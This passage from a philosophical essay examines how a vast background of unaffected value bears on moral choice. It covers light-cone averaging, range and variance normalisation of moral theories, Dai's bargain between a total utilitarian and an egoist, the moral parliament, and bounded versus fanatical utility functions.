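An average utilitarian might try to shrink the background by averaging only over people whom the present can still affect. These people are in the present's future light cone, which contains everything a signal sent now could reach. The ancient Egyptians, all past animals and most distant galaxies lie outside it. One advantage over Grill's proposal to average over people born in the same period is that all observers agree about what lies in an event's future light cone, whereas, as Tarsney and colleagues point out, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether distant births happened in the same period.

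Tarsney and Thomas object that accepting the restriction means giving up the idea that we have reason to make the world better. If an act makes the future light cone better on average but makes the whole world worse, it is hard to see why the improvement in the light cone should count in its favour. A defender could reply that it never made sense to care about the whole world's average, for the reason Parfit gave. But they would still need to explain why average welfare matters within a region whose boundary depends on when and where someone makes a decision.

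Because the boundary moves, two people with the same values can also work against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, agent A chooses first and agent B chooses later. A can create either one person at 0, who will die before B chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after B chooses. B can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that person and creates the one at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. If A creates the person at −1, B counts that person and creates the three at 5, because the average is then 3.5 instead of 2.5. A, who counts everyone, gets an average of 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so A creates the person at −1, a life worse than nothing, only to influence B's choice. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 together with the three at 5, which A rates at 3.75 and B at 5.

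The restriction may not make the background small. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^12 wild mammals and 10^14 wild vertebrates will live in the next hundred years. Most human choices will change which of these animals are born but will hardly affect how many live at each level of welfare, so nearly all of them are background. If a catastrophe for humanity left the mammals unaffected and their average welfare was 0, the sacrifice worth making per unit of risk would be about 400, compared with 2 if there were no background. A catastrophe that also killed the animals would remove them from the background.

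The restriction also doesn't reliably help with solipsism. If Ava averages only over the present and future and expects ten billion people in all, helping the others raises the average by 10^6/10^10, or 10^−4, and she should help them. If she expects 10^17 future people, the effect falls to 10^−11, and she again has more reason to help herself, because of the one-in-a-billion chance that she is alone.

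## Utilities rescaled to a common range

Someone unsure whether average or total utilitarianism is right could treat the theories like the possible results of a gamble and choose the option with the highest expected value. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, examine the main obstacle to this approach, which is that the theories have no common unit of value. For example, halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong on the average view, but refusing to do so is wrong on the total view, because total wellbeing would double. Combining the two verdicts requires knowing how the two wrongs compare in size, and neither theory provides that comparison.

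The same problem arises for people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method leaves the unit of each person's utility arbitrary, so it cannot show whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is stronger than Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

The choice of unit can determine which moral theory prevails. Suppose we treat average and total utilitarianism as agreeing about how much is at stake in worlds with one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's welfare by one point then counts as 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that total utilitarianism would then settle almost every real choice about population size, even for someone who thought it very unlikely to be true. If we instead treat the theories as agreeing about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism would settle almost all of these choices.

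### Subtracting before dividing

A convention for choosing the units is called a normalisation. Range normalisation sets the worst option at 0 and the best at 1, as range adaptation does with rewards:

(U − min) / (max − min).

Variance normalisation measures how far an option lies from the average option, in standard deviations:

(U − mean) / (standard deviation).

A cruder method divides by the maximum alone, U/max.

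Range normalisation and variance normalisation give the same result if we replace U by aU + b. Range normalisation divides one difference in utility by another, and the replacement does not change such ratios. In variance normalisation, the mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so the changes cancel. Division by the maximum gives (aU + b)/(a max + b), which still depends on b because nothing is subtracted before dividing.

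When utility is a sum, a background of B units has the same effect as b. Suppose the rescuer can save nobody, 5 people or 12 people, and each person saved counts as one unit. The table shows the normalised difference between saving 12 and saving 5.

| | No background | Background of 10^20 | Same background, plus an option of saving 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.006 |
| Variance | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.014 |
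| Maximum alone | 0.58 | 7 × 10^−20 | 7 × 10^−20 |

The background makes no difference to the first two methods, but a wider span of options does.

Someone with a single utility function makes the same choices with any of the three methods, because dividing all her utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility. The divisor matters when she adds several utility functions together, because it determines how much each one counts.

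Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two theories, one scale-sensitive and the other scale-insensitive. On the first, A is better than B by 10 units, and the worst and best outcomes are 100 units apart. On the second, B is better than A by 0.05 of the range. After range normalisation, A is ahead by 0.1 on the first theory and behind by 0.05 on the second, so she should choose A. She then discovers that much better and worse outcomes are possible, and the first theory's range grows to 10,000 units. A's advantage on that theory shrinks to 0.001, so she should now choose B. Her choice switches when the range passes 200, although nothing about A or B has changed.

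If she had discovered 10^20 lives that nobody can affect, the utilities of the best and worst outcomes would have risen by the same amount. The range would still be 100, and she would still choose A. Those lives would change her choice only if she counted outcomes in which they go better or worse.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have used range normalisation to combine the preferences of different people. Under relative utilitarianism, one rescales each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and chooses the option with the highest sum. Dhillon and Mertens proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

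The axiom they weakened most is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. It requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a holiday together:

| | Mountains | Beach | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

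The beach wins. If staying at home were not on the list, Ann would give the mountains 1 and the beach 0, Bob would do the reverse, and the two destinations would tie. An option that neither of them wants therefore changes the result, which violates Arrow's axiom.

Dhillon and Mertens think that Arrow's axiom cannot be kept in full if comparisons between people are to rest on their preferences. Comparing the mountains with the beach shows only that Ann and Bob disagree. Their attitudes to a third option show that Bob's preference is stronger, at least relative to the rest of what he cares about. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the part of the axiom that prevents a group from responding to how strong its members' preferences are.

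This explains why a third option can be informative, but not which third options we should count. Suppose we add a holiday on the moon, which Ann would love and Bob would find no better than the beach. After rescaling, the gap between Ann's other options would shrink, while the gap between Bob's would stay the same.

### Equal say for moral theories

Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories. Amartya Sen, discussing people, and Andrew Sepielli, discussing theories, objected that equalising the range is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the distance from the mean to the minimum, or from the maximum to the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think we can choose between these methods by asking which gives equally probable theories equal influence.

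Equalising the distance from the maximum to the mean fails this test. Suppose that nine options are worth 10 and one is worth 0 on one theory, and that a second theory reverses these values, so that nine are worth 0 and one is worth 10. The maximum is 1 unit above the mean on the first theory and 9 units above it on the second. After normalisation, a difference on the first theory therefore counts nine times as much as an equal difference on the second.

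Range normalisation treats these two theories alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe another case where it seems to fail. Sophie has a murderer at her door and can save her family by lying. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value cannot rise above that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and every option is simply permitted or forbidden. On the second theory, lying moves her from the top of the range to the bottom, a loss of 0.01 after weighting by probability. If her family has four members, saving them is worth about 4 lives on a range of 20 billion, or 2 × 10^−10. Under range normalisation, she should therefore tell the truth, even if she gave the absolutist theory a probability of only one in a hundred million.

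Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's influence because that theory puts every option at one extreme or the other, so its standard deviation is large compared with its range. On the utilitarian theory, most options lie far from both limits. But this may not be enough to help Sophie. If half of all options are forbidden, lying is two standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist theory, or 0.02 after weighting. Saving four people outweighs this only if the standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is below about 200 lives. If a tiny fraction of the options she counts affect billions of people, the standard deviation will be far larger than that.

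Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance normalisation. The first represents a theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives the options. With two options, theories that rate both equally lie on a diagonal line and have no influence. A theory's influence is measured by its distance from this line, so a theory that values the options at −4 and 1 has five times the influence of one that values them at 3 and 4. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variances. This result assumes straight-line distance, which they acknowledge is not obviously the right choice. Measuring distance by the largest coordinate difference leads to range normalisation instead.

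The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. Becoming very slightly more confident in a theory has some chance of changing the decision, and that theory would rate the change as an improvement of some size. Under certain assumptions about ignorance, the expected improvement is the same for every theory only if the variances are equal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support.

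One objection is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If little is at stake according to some theory, we should presumably say so instead of magnifying its differences to match those of other theories. The three disagree about whether giving theories an equal say has any bearing on how they really compare. They think it can still guide a compromise for people who don't want an improbable theory with enormous stakes to determine their choices, or who believe that there is no fact about how the theories compare.

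### Which options to count

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, is less convinced by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he points out that listing the same option several times changes the variance but not the range. Suppose there are three options, and the theories give them these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (probability 45%) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
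| Theory 2 (probability 55%) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With variance normalisation, the difference between A and B is 2.45 on theory 1 and 2.12 on theory 2. After weighting, this is 1.10 in favour of A and 1.17 in favour of B, so B wins. If someone lists eight versions of C that differ only in the colour of the proposal's ink, the differences become 4.47 and 3.33, or 2.01 and 1.83 after weighting, and A wins. Under range normalisation, B wins in both cases. Armstrong concludes that range normalisation is simplistic but has the best formal properties, though he finds it odd that the worst possible outcome should matter so much.

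According to Armstrong, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and does not let one theory dictate the result must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. One reader disliked letting remote possibilities set the weights and suggested giving a dollar the same value on every theory. The reader acknowledged that if money has almost no value on a theory, everything else on that theory would then be worth an enormous number of dollars.

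Lockhart's version counts only the options available in the current decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such methods narrow, and prove that they all lead to cycles. Suppose someone's confidence is divided among three theories:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory R (40%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory S (30%) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory T (30%) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are only two options, a narrow method rescales every difference in utility between them to the same size, so the option favored with more probability is chosen. B is chosen over A by 70% to 30%, C over B by 70% to 30%, and A over C by 60% to 40%.

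Their own proposal is to average the range or variance over all the sets of options that the person might ever face, weighted by the person's fundamental prior, which is the set of probabilities the person would assign before having any evidence. This lets some decisions have higher stakes than others. For example, a choice about whether to tell a lie can be minor for a utilitarian and serious for a Kantian. It also keeps the units fixed as the person's evidence changes. If the person who switched from A to B had a prior that gave equal probability to ranges of 100 and 10,000, the average is 5,050, and A's advantage of 10 units counts as about 0.002 both before and after she learns that the world is larger. She should therefore choose B all along.

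The broad method is hard to use, since hardly anyone knows how an option compares with all the options they might have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which may differ from a procedure people can follow. Even with a fixed prior, the result still depends on which options count. Two people with the same evidence and the same confidence in each theory can still have to choose differently because they had different priors about possible options.

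### Tom and Eve

A larger world can also affect how people with different values share power if they make a deal before they know how large the world is. In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a bargain between Tom, a total utilitarian who gives the distant future almost full weight, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support 10^120 computational operations or an unimaginably larger number. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the number is 10^120, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger one.

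Tom wants the money to improve the chances of a good long-term future, which would contain far more value in the larger universe. If a dollar is worth k times as much to him there, his expected gain, measured in dollars in the smaller universe, is

½ × 100,000k − ½ × 1,000,000,

which is positive whenever k is greater than 10. Eve gains $450,000 on average.

The deal appeals to Tom only because people could use the extra computation. If they couldn't, a dollar would do as much good in either universe, k would be 1, and he would refuse. Dai's bargain therefore concerns how much people can affect, whereas the rescuer's choice has no effect on the 10^20 lives.

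Tom and Eve do not need a common unit, because each compares dollars in one universe with dollars in the other on their own scale. Relabelling either scale therefore leaves the deal as attractive as before. Discovering a larger universe also gives more money to the person who cares about scale, whereas in the example of A and B, discovering a wider range reduced the influence of the theory that was sensitive to scale.

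Broad normalisation can produce the same pattern as the bargain. Suppose that, on the scale-sensitive theory, A is better than B by 10 units in the small world and by 1,000 in the large one. Dividing by the average range of 5,050 gives differences of about 0.002 and 0.198. If the other theory favours B by 0.05 in both worlds, B wins in the small world and A in the large one. But the first theory gets nothing in return for losing in the small world, whereas Tom accepts the risk of losing his money because he expects a gain that he values more.

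Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses similar deals that people might make before advanced AI transforms the economy. In its example, a certain moral view has a 10% probability of being correct. Ava thinks resources do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values them equally either way. Each will have 50 units whatever happens. Ben promises Ava his 50 units if the view is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is not. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the expected good that Ava can do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

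With enough trading partners, Ava could sell everything she would own if the view were false and buy resources for the case where it is true. At fair odds, she would then have ten times as much in that case, because its probability is one tenth. This limit would be the same if the stakes were 10^100 times as high instead of 100 times. In Dai's example, where the odds are even, fair terms would at most double Tom's wealth in the larger universe. If k is large enough, he is happy to accept terms that increase it by only a tenth.

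### The moral parliament

Dai then applied the bargain to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that such a person imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Before learning the size of the universe, delegates for total utilitarianism would trade away votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Our best cosmology suggests that our universe is one of the small ones, with room for about 10^120 operations. If the delegates had made that trade, total utilitarians would now have little influence, and the person should care much less about filling the universe with worthwhile lives. Dai admitted that he still cared, and asked whether he should act as if the deal had been made.

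For two separate people, the answer seems to be no. Someone whose house has not burned down owes nothing to an insurer they never dealt with, because that insurer would have paid nothing after a fire. This is true even if a policy would have been worth buying. Likewise, Eve has no claim on Tom's million because she never risked her $100,000.

The case for acting on the deal is stronger when one person holds all the theories, because nobody else's consent is needed. Dai pointed out that if the delegates cannot trade, the person may end up with a plan that every theory considers worse than some alternative. Some decision theorists think you should be updateless, meaning that you follow whatever policy would have looked best before you learned anything. An updateless person would have given total utilitarians more power in a large universe, so it makes sense for that person to give them less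 in a small one, even without an explicit agreement. *Universes can specialize* (2026) suggests keeping deals that looked good from behind a veil of ignorance after the veil has lifted, including deals that give you more power where more is at stake.

But a total utilitarian who knows that the universe is small would be giving up real influence for a large universe that does not exist, and has no reason to do so if they judge acts by what they can still bring about. The terms of the deal are also unclear, because they depend on the probabilities the person would have assigned before learning any physics and on which theories were represented. Armstrong mentions a view on which the value of a population is its average utility multiplied by two to the power of its size. Delegates for that view would value large universes, and so influence in them, even more than total utilitarians do, and might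 have secured that influence instead. So without a real agreement, a person should act as if bound only if they accept updatelessness and can say what the terms would have been. Even then, the deal does not show that the lives they could create are worth any less.

Dai returned to the subject in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). Astronomical waste is Bostrom's term for the opportunities lost by not settling the universe (LessWrong, *Astronomical Waste*). Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might reject the argument from the bargain, and suggests looking for ways to influence universes much larger than ours. For example, we might be living in a computer simulation run in such a universe, and our descendants might escape from it or persuade those running it to let them out. Dai thinks it would be very easy to make a philosophical mistake in pursuing this, and therefore wants our civilisation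 and any advanced AI it builds to become better at philosophy first. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* still lists the possibility of influencing larger universes among the problems that need more attention.

If Dai is right, some of what looks like background is foreground, because our choices could change it. A total utilitarian would then have to compare what an hour's work could achieve there and here, as the rescuer compared the larger problem elsewhere with the one in her own town.

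## Bounded and curved functions of the total

The logarithmic agent ranks worlds by their total value, T, but maximises the expectation of a curved function of it, u(T) = ln T. Many economists prefer a function with a ceiling, as Wilkinson notes in *In defence of fanaticism*. Expected utility then has a ceiling too, so a tiny chance of a vast prize cannot outweigh everything else.

The effect of a larger world on such an agent depends on how the function curves. With some bounded functions, a fixed background changes none of the agent's choices. With others, it makes the agent bolder or more cautious, and with a few it makes local choices worthless.

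### The linear-or-exponential theorem

If a continuous increasing function of the total T ranks gambles the same way whatever fixed amount is added to the world, then it is T, −e^(−kT) or e^(kT) for some k > 0, up to a positive affine transformation.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this while studying agents who collect rewards over many steps. The reward already collected is background to the next step, and they ask when an agent can ignore it. The core of their proof is short:

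1. Let φ(h) be the sure gain that is exactly as good as an even chance of gaining h, when the total starts at 0. Then u(φ(h)) = ½u(0) + ½u(h).
2. If the background never matters, the same sure gain must match the same gamble when the total starts at any other level x. So u(x + φ(h)) = ½u(x) + ½u(x + h).
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to h and set h = 0. Since φ(0) = 0, this gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives ¼u″(x) = φ″(0)u′(x).
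4. The ratio u″/u′ is therefore the same number at every total. If it is zero, u is a straight line. Otherwise the slope of u grows or shrinks at a constant rate, which makes u exponential.

Economists call −u″/u′ absolute risk aversion. It measures how much an agent dislikes a small risk of a given size. By the theorem, the background is irrelevant only if this dislike is the same at every total. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that utility functions with this property are useful to economists who cannot observe people's wealth.

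### A ceiling that changes nothing

The function u = 1 − e^(−T/100) is exponential and never exceeds 1. Adding a background of B units gives

u(B + x) − u(B + y) = e^(−B/100) × [u(x) − u(y)],

so for this agent, adding 1,000 units to the world has the same effect on the numbers as a relabelling with a = e^(−10). Every difference becomes about 22,000 times smaller and every choice stays the same. An even chance of 22 units is worth 10.4 units for certain to her, whether the rest of the world holds nothing or 10^20 units.

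Her caution about large prizes also stays the same. She would not give up a certain 100 units for a 63% chance of any prize, however large, because that chance adds at most 0.63 to her expected utility, while the 100 units add 0.632. Replacing 100 in the formula with a larger number raises the stakes at which she becomes this cautious, but those stakes still do not grow with the world.

The function has a ceiling but no floor, because it falls without limit as T becomes more negative. If totals can be arbitrarily bad, no linear or exponential function has both a ceiling and a floor. An agent who wants both must therefore let the background affect some choices.

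### Ten for certain or an even chance of 22

The function u = T/(T + 100) also has a ceiling of 1 but approaches it more slowly. Suppose an agent with this function can choose between 10 units for certain and a 50% chance of 22 units. The table shows how much utility each option adds and the sure gain that would be as good as the gamble.

| Background | 10 for certain | Even chance of 22 | Sure gain as good as the gamble |
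|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0902 | 9.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.00082 | 0.00089 | 10.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 × 10^−9 | 1.10 × 10^−9 | 10.9999 |

She takes the 10 units when there is no background and gambles when the background is 1,000, switching once the background passes 10. The amounts of utility at stake are about a hundred times smaller in the second row than in the first, but she still prefers one option to the other. She moves towards risk neutrality, at which she would value the gamble at its average payout of 11.

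The reason is that a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. For small x,

u(B + x) ≈ u(B) + u′(B)x,

so the difference in expected utility between two options is about u′(B) × (E[x₁] − E[x₂]). The slope u′(B) may be minute, but it multiplies both options alike and cannot change which is better.

For this function, the gain in utility falls short of the straight-line estimate by a fraction x/(B + 100 + x). With no background, the shortfall is 18% for a gain of 22 and 9% for a gain of 10, and this difference is enough to cancel the gamble's 10% advantage in average payout. With a background of 1,000, the shortfalls are only 2% and 0.9%, so the gamble has the higher expected utility.

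The approximation fails when the stakes are as large as the background. If B is 1,000, an even chance of 2,200 units is worth the same as 550 units for certain, which is half its average payout. In a world of 10^20 units, the rescuer could treat this function as a straight line for choices affecting five people or five billion, but not for one affecting 10^20 people.

Not every smooth bounded function straightens out as the total grows. An agent with u = 1 − e^(−(T/100)²) gambles on the 22 units when there is no background. With a background of 10,000, the agent values the same gamble at only about a third of a unit received for certain, because the curve bends more sharply relative to its slope as the total grows. So we cannot tell from an upper bound alone whether a larger world makes an agent more or less willing to take risks.

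### Hard caps and separate concerns

A hard cap behaves differently from all of these functions. Suppose u = min(T, K), so utility equals the total up to K and stays at K beyond it. With K = 1,000, the agent gambles on the 22 units as long as the background is below 980. Between 980 and 1,000 she takes the sure gain, because too much of the larger prize would exceed the cap. Once the background reaches 1,000, neither option adds any utility.

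If the rescuer's utility were capped once the total reached a trillion units, and she learned that the world already held 10^20, she would have no reason to save the five people. The feeling that a vast world makes her choice worthless would then be correct. But she would also have no reason to save everyone on Earth, which is a strong reason to reject the cap.

With a smooth ceiling, local choices keep some value, and whether she should still act depends on what else she cares about. Suppose a rescue adds 10 units to the total, and going out in the rain lowers her own welfare by 1 unit, which counts towards the total like anyone else's. The net gain is 9 units, so she should go however much welfare there is elsewhere. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* describes this as everything evening out, because the value of what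 one gives up shrinks along with the value of the good one does.

The shrinking can change her choice if she counts her comfort separately. Suppose her utility is T/(T + 100), minus 0.01 if she gets wet. The rescue adds 0.0909 when nobody else exists, so she goes. With a background of 1,000 it adds only 0.0008, so she stays at home. The larger background shrinks what the rescue adds but not the 0.01 she loses by getting wet.

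### Bounding the parts

Someone attracted to ceilings could put one on each region of the world and then add up the results. If galaxy r contains vᵣ units of value, the value of the world is

V = g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … + g(vₙ), where g(v) = v/(v + 100).

This is an additively separable function of the galaxies, so whatever happens in other galaxies cancels. If the number of galaxies is fixed at n, the sum also cannot exceed n.

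One difficulty is that the total value depends on where the boundaries are drawn. A region with 200 units contributes 0.67, but if we split it into two regions of 100 units, each contributes 0.5, for a total of 1. The ancient Egyptians also lived in the rescuer's galaxy, so they would still affect her choices. To exclude them, we would have to divide regions by time as well as space, and it is hard to see why value should depend on where such lines fall.

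Individual lives have less arbitrary boundaries. One could cap the value each life contributes, however long or happy it is, and add up the lives without limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that extra years of happy life have bounded value, but find the idea more plausible than a limit on the value of other goods. On the usual utilitarian view, improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one. If only the value of each life is capped, the background doesn't affect the rescuer's decision, but a tiny chance of creating a vast number of lives can still outweigh the five.

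### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas object that a ceiling on the utility of the whole world makes our choices depend on what happens in places and times we cannot influence. They think that if we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty, it would be implausible to call this trivial just because many great things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. A defender of a smooth ceiling can reply that the improvement adds little utility but may still add far more than anything else we could do.

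Their main example, which is harder to answer, concerns distant lives whose existence is uncertain in a way that corresponds to the agent's own options. The following version uses smaller numbers.

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a distant galaxy, whatever one does | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that option 1 creates here | 10^18 | 0 | 0 |
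| Lives that option 2 creates here | 0 | 1 million | 0 |

Option 1 has 500 times option 2's chance of success and would create a trillion times as many lives. If the distant galaxy were empty, an agent with u = T/(T + 100) would choose option 1. But option 1 creates lives only in cases where a million others already bring her utility close to its ceiling, so it adds about 0.00005 to her expected utility. Option 2 creates lives in cases where there would otherwise be none, so it adds about 0.001, and she must choose it.

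The exponential function leads to the same conclusion. It keeps a background of fixed size from affecting an agent's choices, but here the size of the background varies with the success of option 1.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adapts an argument from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell that no function avoids the problem if it leads the agent to refuse long shots. Suppose an agent with u = T/(T + 10) can create one life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. With no background lives, she creates the one life, because its expected utility is 0.091 and the gamble's is 0.052. Now suppose a distant planet will contain no lives in exactly the cases where her gamble would succeed, and otherwise from 1 to 10 lives, each number having a probability of 9%. The combined number of lives then has the following probabilities.

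| Total number of lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She creates one life for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| She gambles | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The only difference is that gambling moves one percentage point of probability from 1 life to 11. Anyone who prefers more lives should now gamble, with or without a ceiling. This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. An agent who accepts this principle but refuses the gamble when it is considered on its own must let her choice depend on the distant planet. The same construction works for a chance of one in a million, with a larger prize and a longer list of possible populations.

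Someone with a bounded function may also have to act on a far-fetched theory of history. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, the people of a utopia have good evidence that past generations lived equally well, but cannot rule out that someone falsified the records. Suppose the past contributes a million units if the records are true and 100 if they are false, and the chance of falsification is one in a thousand. One policy would add 1,000 units if the records are true, and another would add 10 units if they are false. With u = T/(T + 100), the second policy adds about 240 times as much expected utility. Similarly, Ava, the average utilitarian, favoured herself because her choice had far more effect in the unlikely case.

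A participant in the LessWrong discussion replies that such cases hardly matter in practice. If all the welfare in ancient Egypt counted as one point, the ceiling could still be above 10^100. The function would then be almost straight over any range that human choices affect, so facts about Egypt would make no difference to ordinary decisions. This is a good defence of the function in everyday use, but an agent with such a high ceiling will accept some extremely small chances of extremely large prizes, which the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

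### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate what is at stake with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

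They show that every theory must be reckless, be timid or reject transitivity, and that all three options are unattractive. A reckless theory favours trading any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large one. A timid theory at some point lets a slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the prize. Someone who maximises expected utility is reckless if their utility for finite goods has no upper bound, and timid if it has one.

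With u = T/(T + 100), where T is the number of extra years, the dying person would accept five trades and refuse the sixth, keeping a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years over a 99.4% chance of a million. Many people find that reasonable, but timidity can also be extreme at even odds. Suppose a coin toss gives someone 10^10 years of happy life on heads, which brings them very close to the upper limit of their utility, and an hour of misery on tails. They might refuse to have the prize raised to 10^80 years just because the misery would last one second longer.

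Kosonen raises the further problem that people who combine bounded utility with an additive view of value will sometimes choose an option that is better for no one and worse for some. A simple example assumes that a prospect's value for a person is the average welfare it gives them. Under the first option, a coin toss gives two people 100 units each on heads and nothing on tails. Under the second, the coin decides which of them gets 98 units and which gets nothing. Each person's average is 50 under the first option and 49 under the second. But the second guarantees a total of 98, instead of 200 or 0, and with u = T/(T + 100) this raises expected utility from 0.33 to 0.49. The exponential function also favours the second option, although it is worse for both people.

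The reckless alternative also has serious problems. Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on speculative research that might one day allow an enormous number of blissful lives. Even if the research has one chance in 10^100 of succeeding, maximising the expected total means funding it when the number of lives is large enough. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom which suggests that lowering the risk of human extinction by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 people, even though letting them die would almost certainly achieve nothing.

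Wilkinson calls accepting such trades fanaticism, and defends it as less bad than the alternatives. He argues that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable. For example, many people in one study considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism, but does not by itself show that the trades are good.

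How much protection a ceiling gives can itself depend on the background. With u = T/(T + 100), an agent will give up a sure gain of x for a chance p of an enormous prize whenever

p > x/(B + 100 + x).

For a sure gain of 10, the required chance is 9% with no background, 0.9% with a background of 1,000, and about one in 10^19 with a background of 10^20. The prize must also be large compared with the background. So if an agent adopted this function to avoid fanatical gambles, it would no longer protect her from many of them in a world as large as the rescuer's. The exponential function keeps the required chance the same whatever the background, but it makes her extremely cautious about large prizes in every world.

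### A limit on separability

The galaxy example seems to favour unbounded utility, because an agent who maximises the expected total ignores the distant lives. Russell shows that this advantage has limits. He proves that if gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes, stochastic dominance conflicts with the principle that adding the same distant gamble to two local gambles never changes their ranking.

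His example uses a gamble W that creates 2 lives with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. A separate coin determines two other gambles, X and Y:

- X creates 1 life if the coin lands heads, and twice as many lives as W minus 1 if it lands tails.
- Y creates 1 life if the coin lands tails, and twice as many lives as W minus 1 if it lands heads.

Taken alone, X has a ½ chance of 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. That is one life fewer than W at each probability, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance, and better than Y for the same reason. If distant gambles never matter, then W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives, as many as the two copies of W, so neither pair can be better than the other.

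The expected number of lives in W is infinite, so this result does not affect the cancellation for the rescuer, whose options have finite expectations. But it does mean that a defender of unbounded utility cannot appeal to a general principle that distant events are irrelevant. Kosonen, following Russell, doubts that anyone can justify a version of the principle restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes without also justifying the general one. Wilkinson accepts that the general version is untenable but thinks a more careful Egyptology argument for fanaticism survives.

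### Bounding the difference one makes

An agent could try to keep the ceiling without the dependence on Egypt by applying the function to the difference she makes. If x is the value she adds compared with doing nothing, she maximises the expected value of g(x), for instance g(x) = x/(x + 100). A fixed background no longer appears in the calculation, so discoveries about its size cannot change how much protection the ceiling gives.

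Taking the difference between options removes the background's effect only if it is done before the bounded function is applied. The person who started the LessWrong discussion hoped that the philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expected value theory would help, since it compares options by the differences between their utilities. But other participants explained that the theory takes these differences after applying the bounded function. For a bounded function, this only rearranges the same sum, so the background has the same effect as before.

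Subtracting first makes an agent's decision depend on whether she evaluates gambles separately or together, even though the results are the same. Suppose 1,000 rescuers each choose between 10 units for certain and an even chance of 22, with a separate coin for each. Each values the gamble at only 9.91 units for certain and takes the 10, so together they produce 10,000 units. If they had all gambled, they would have produced 11,000 on average, with a 99.8% chance of more than 10,000. A single agent who evaluated all 1,000 gambles together would value them at about 10,990 units for certain and accept them.

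Mu and colleagues study a firm whose employees choose independently. They find that the employees' combined choices are guaranteed to respect stochastic dominance only if everyone uses the same rule and the rule is additive. A rule is additive if it values two independent gambles together at the sum of the sure amounts it considers each one worth. Exponential functions satisfy this condition, but x/(x + 100) does not. A group of exponential agents would therefore value 1,000 identical, independent gambles at 1,000 times the value of one.

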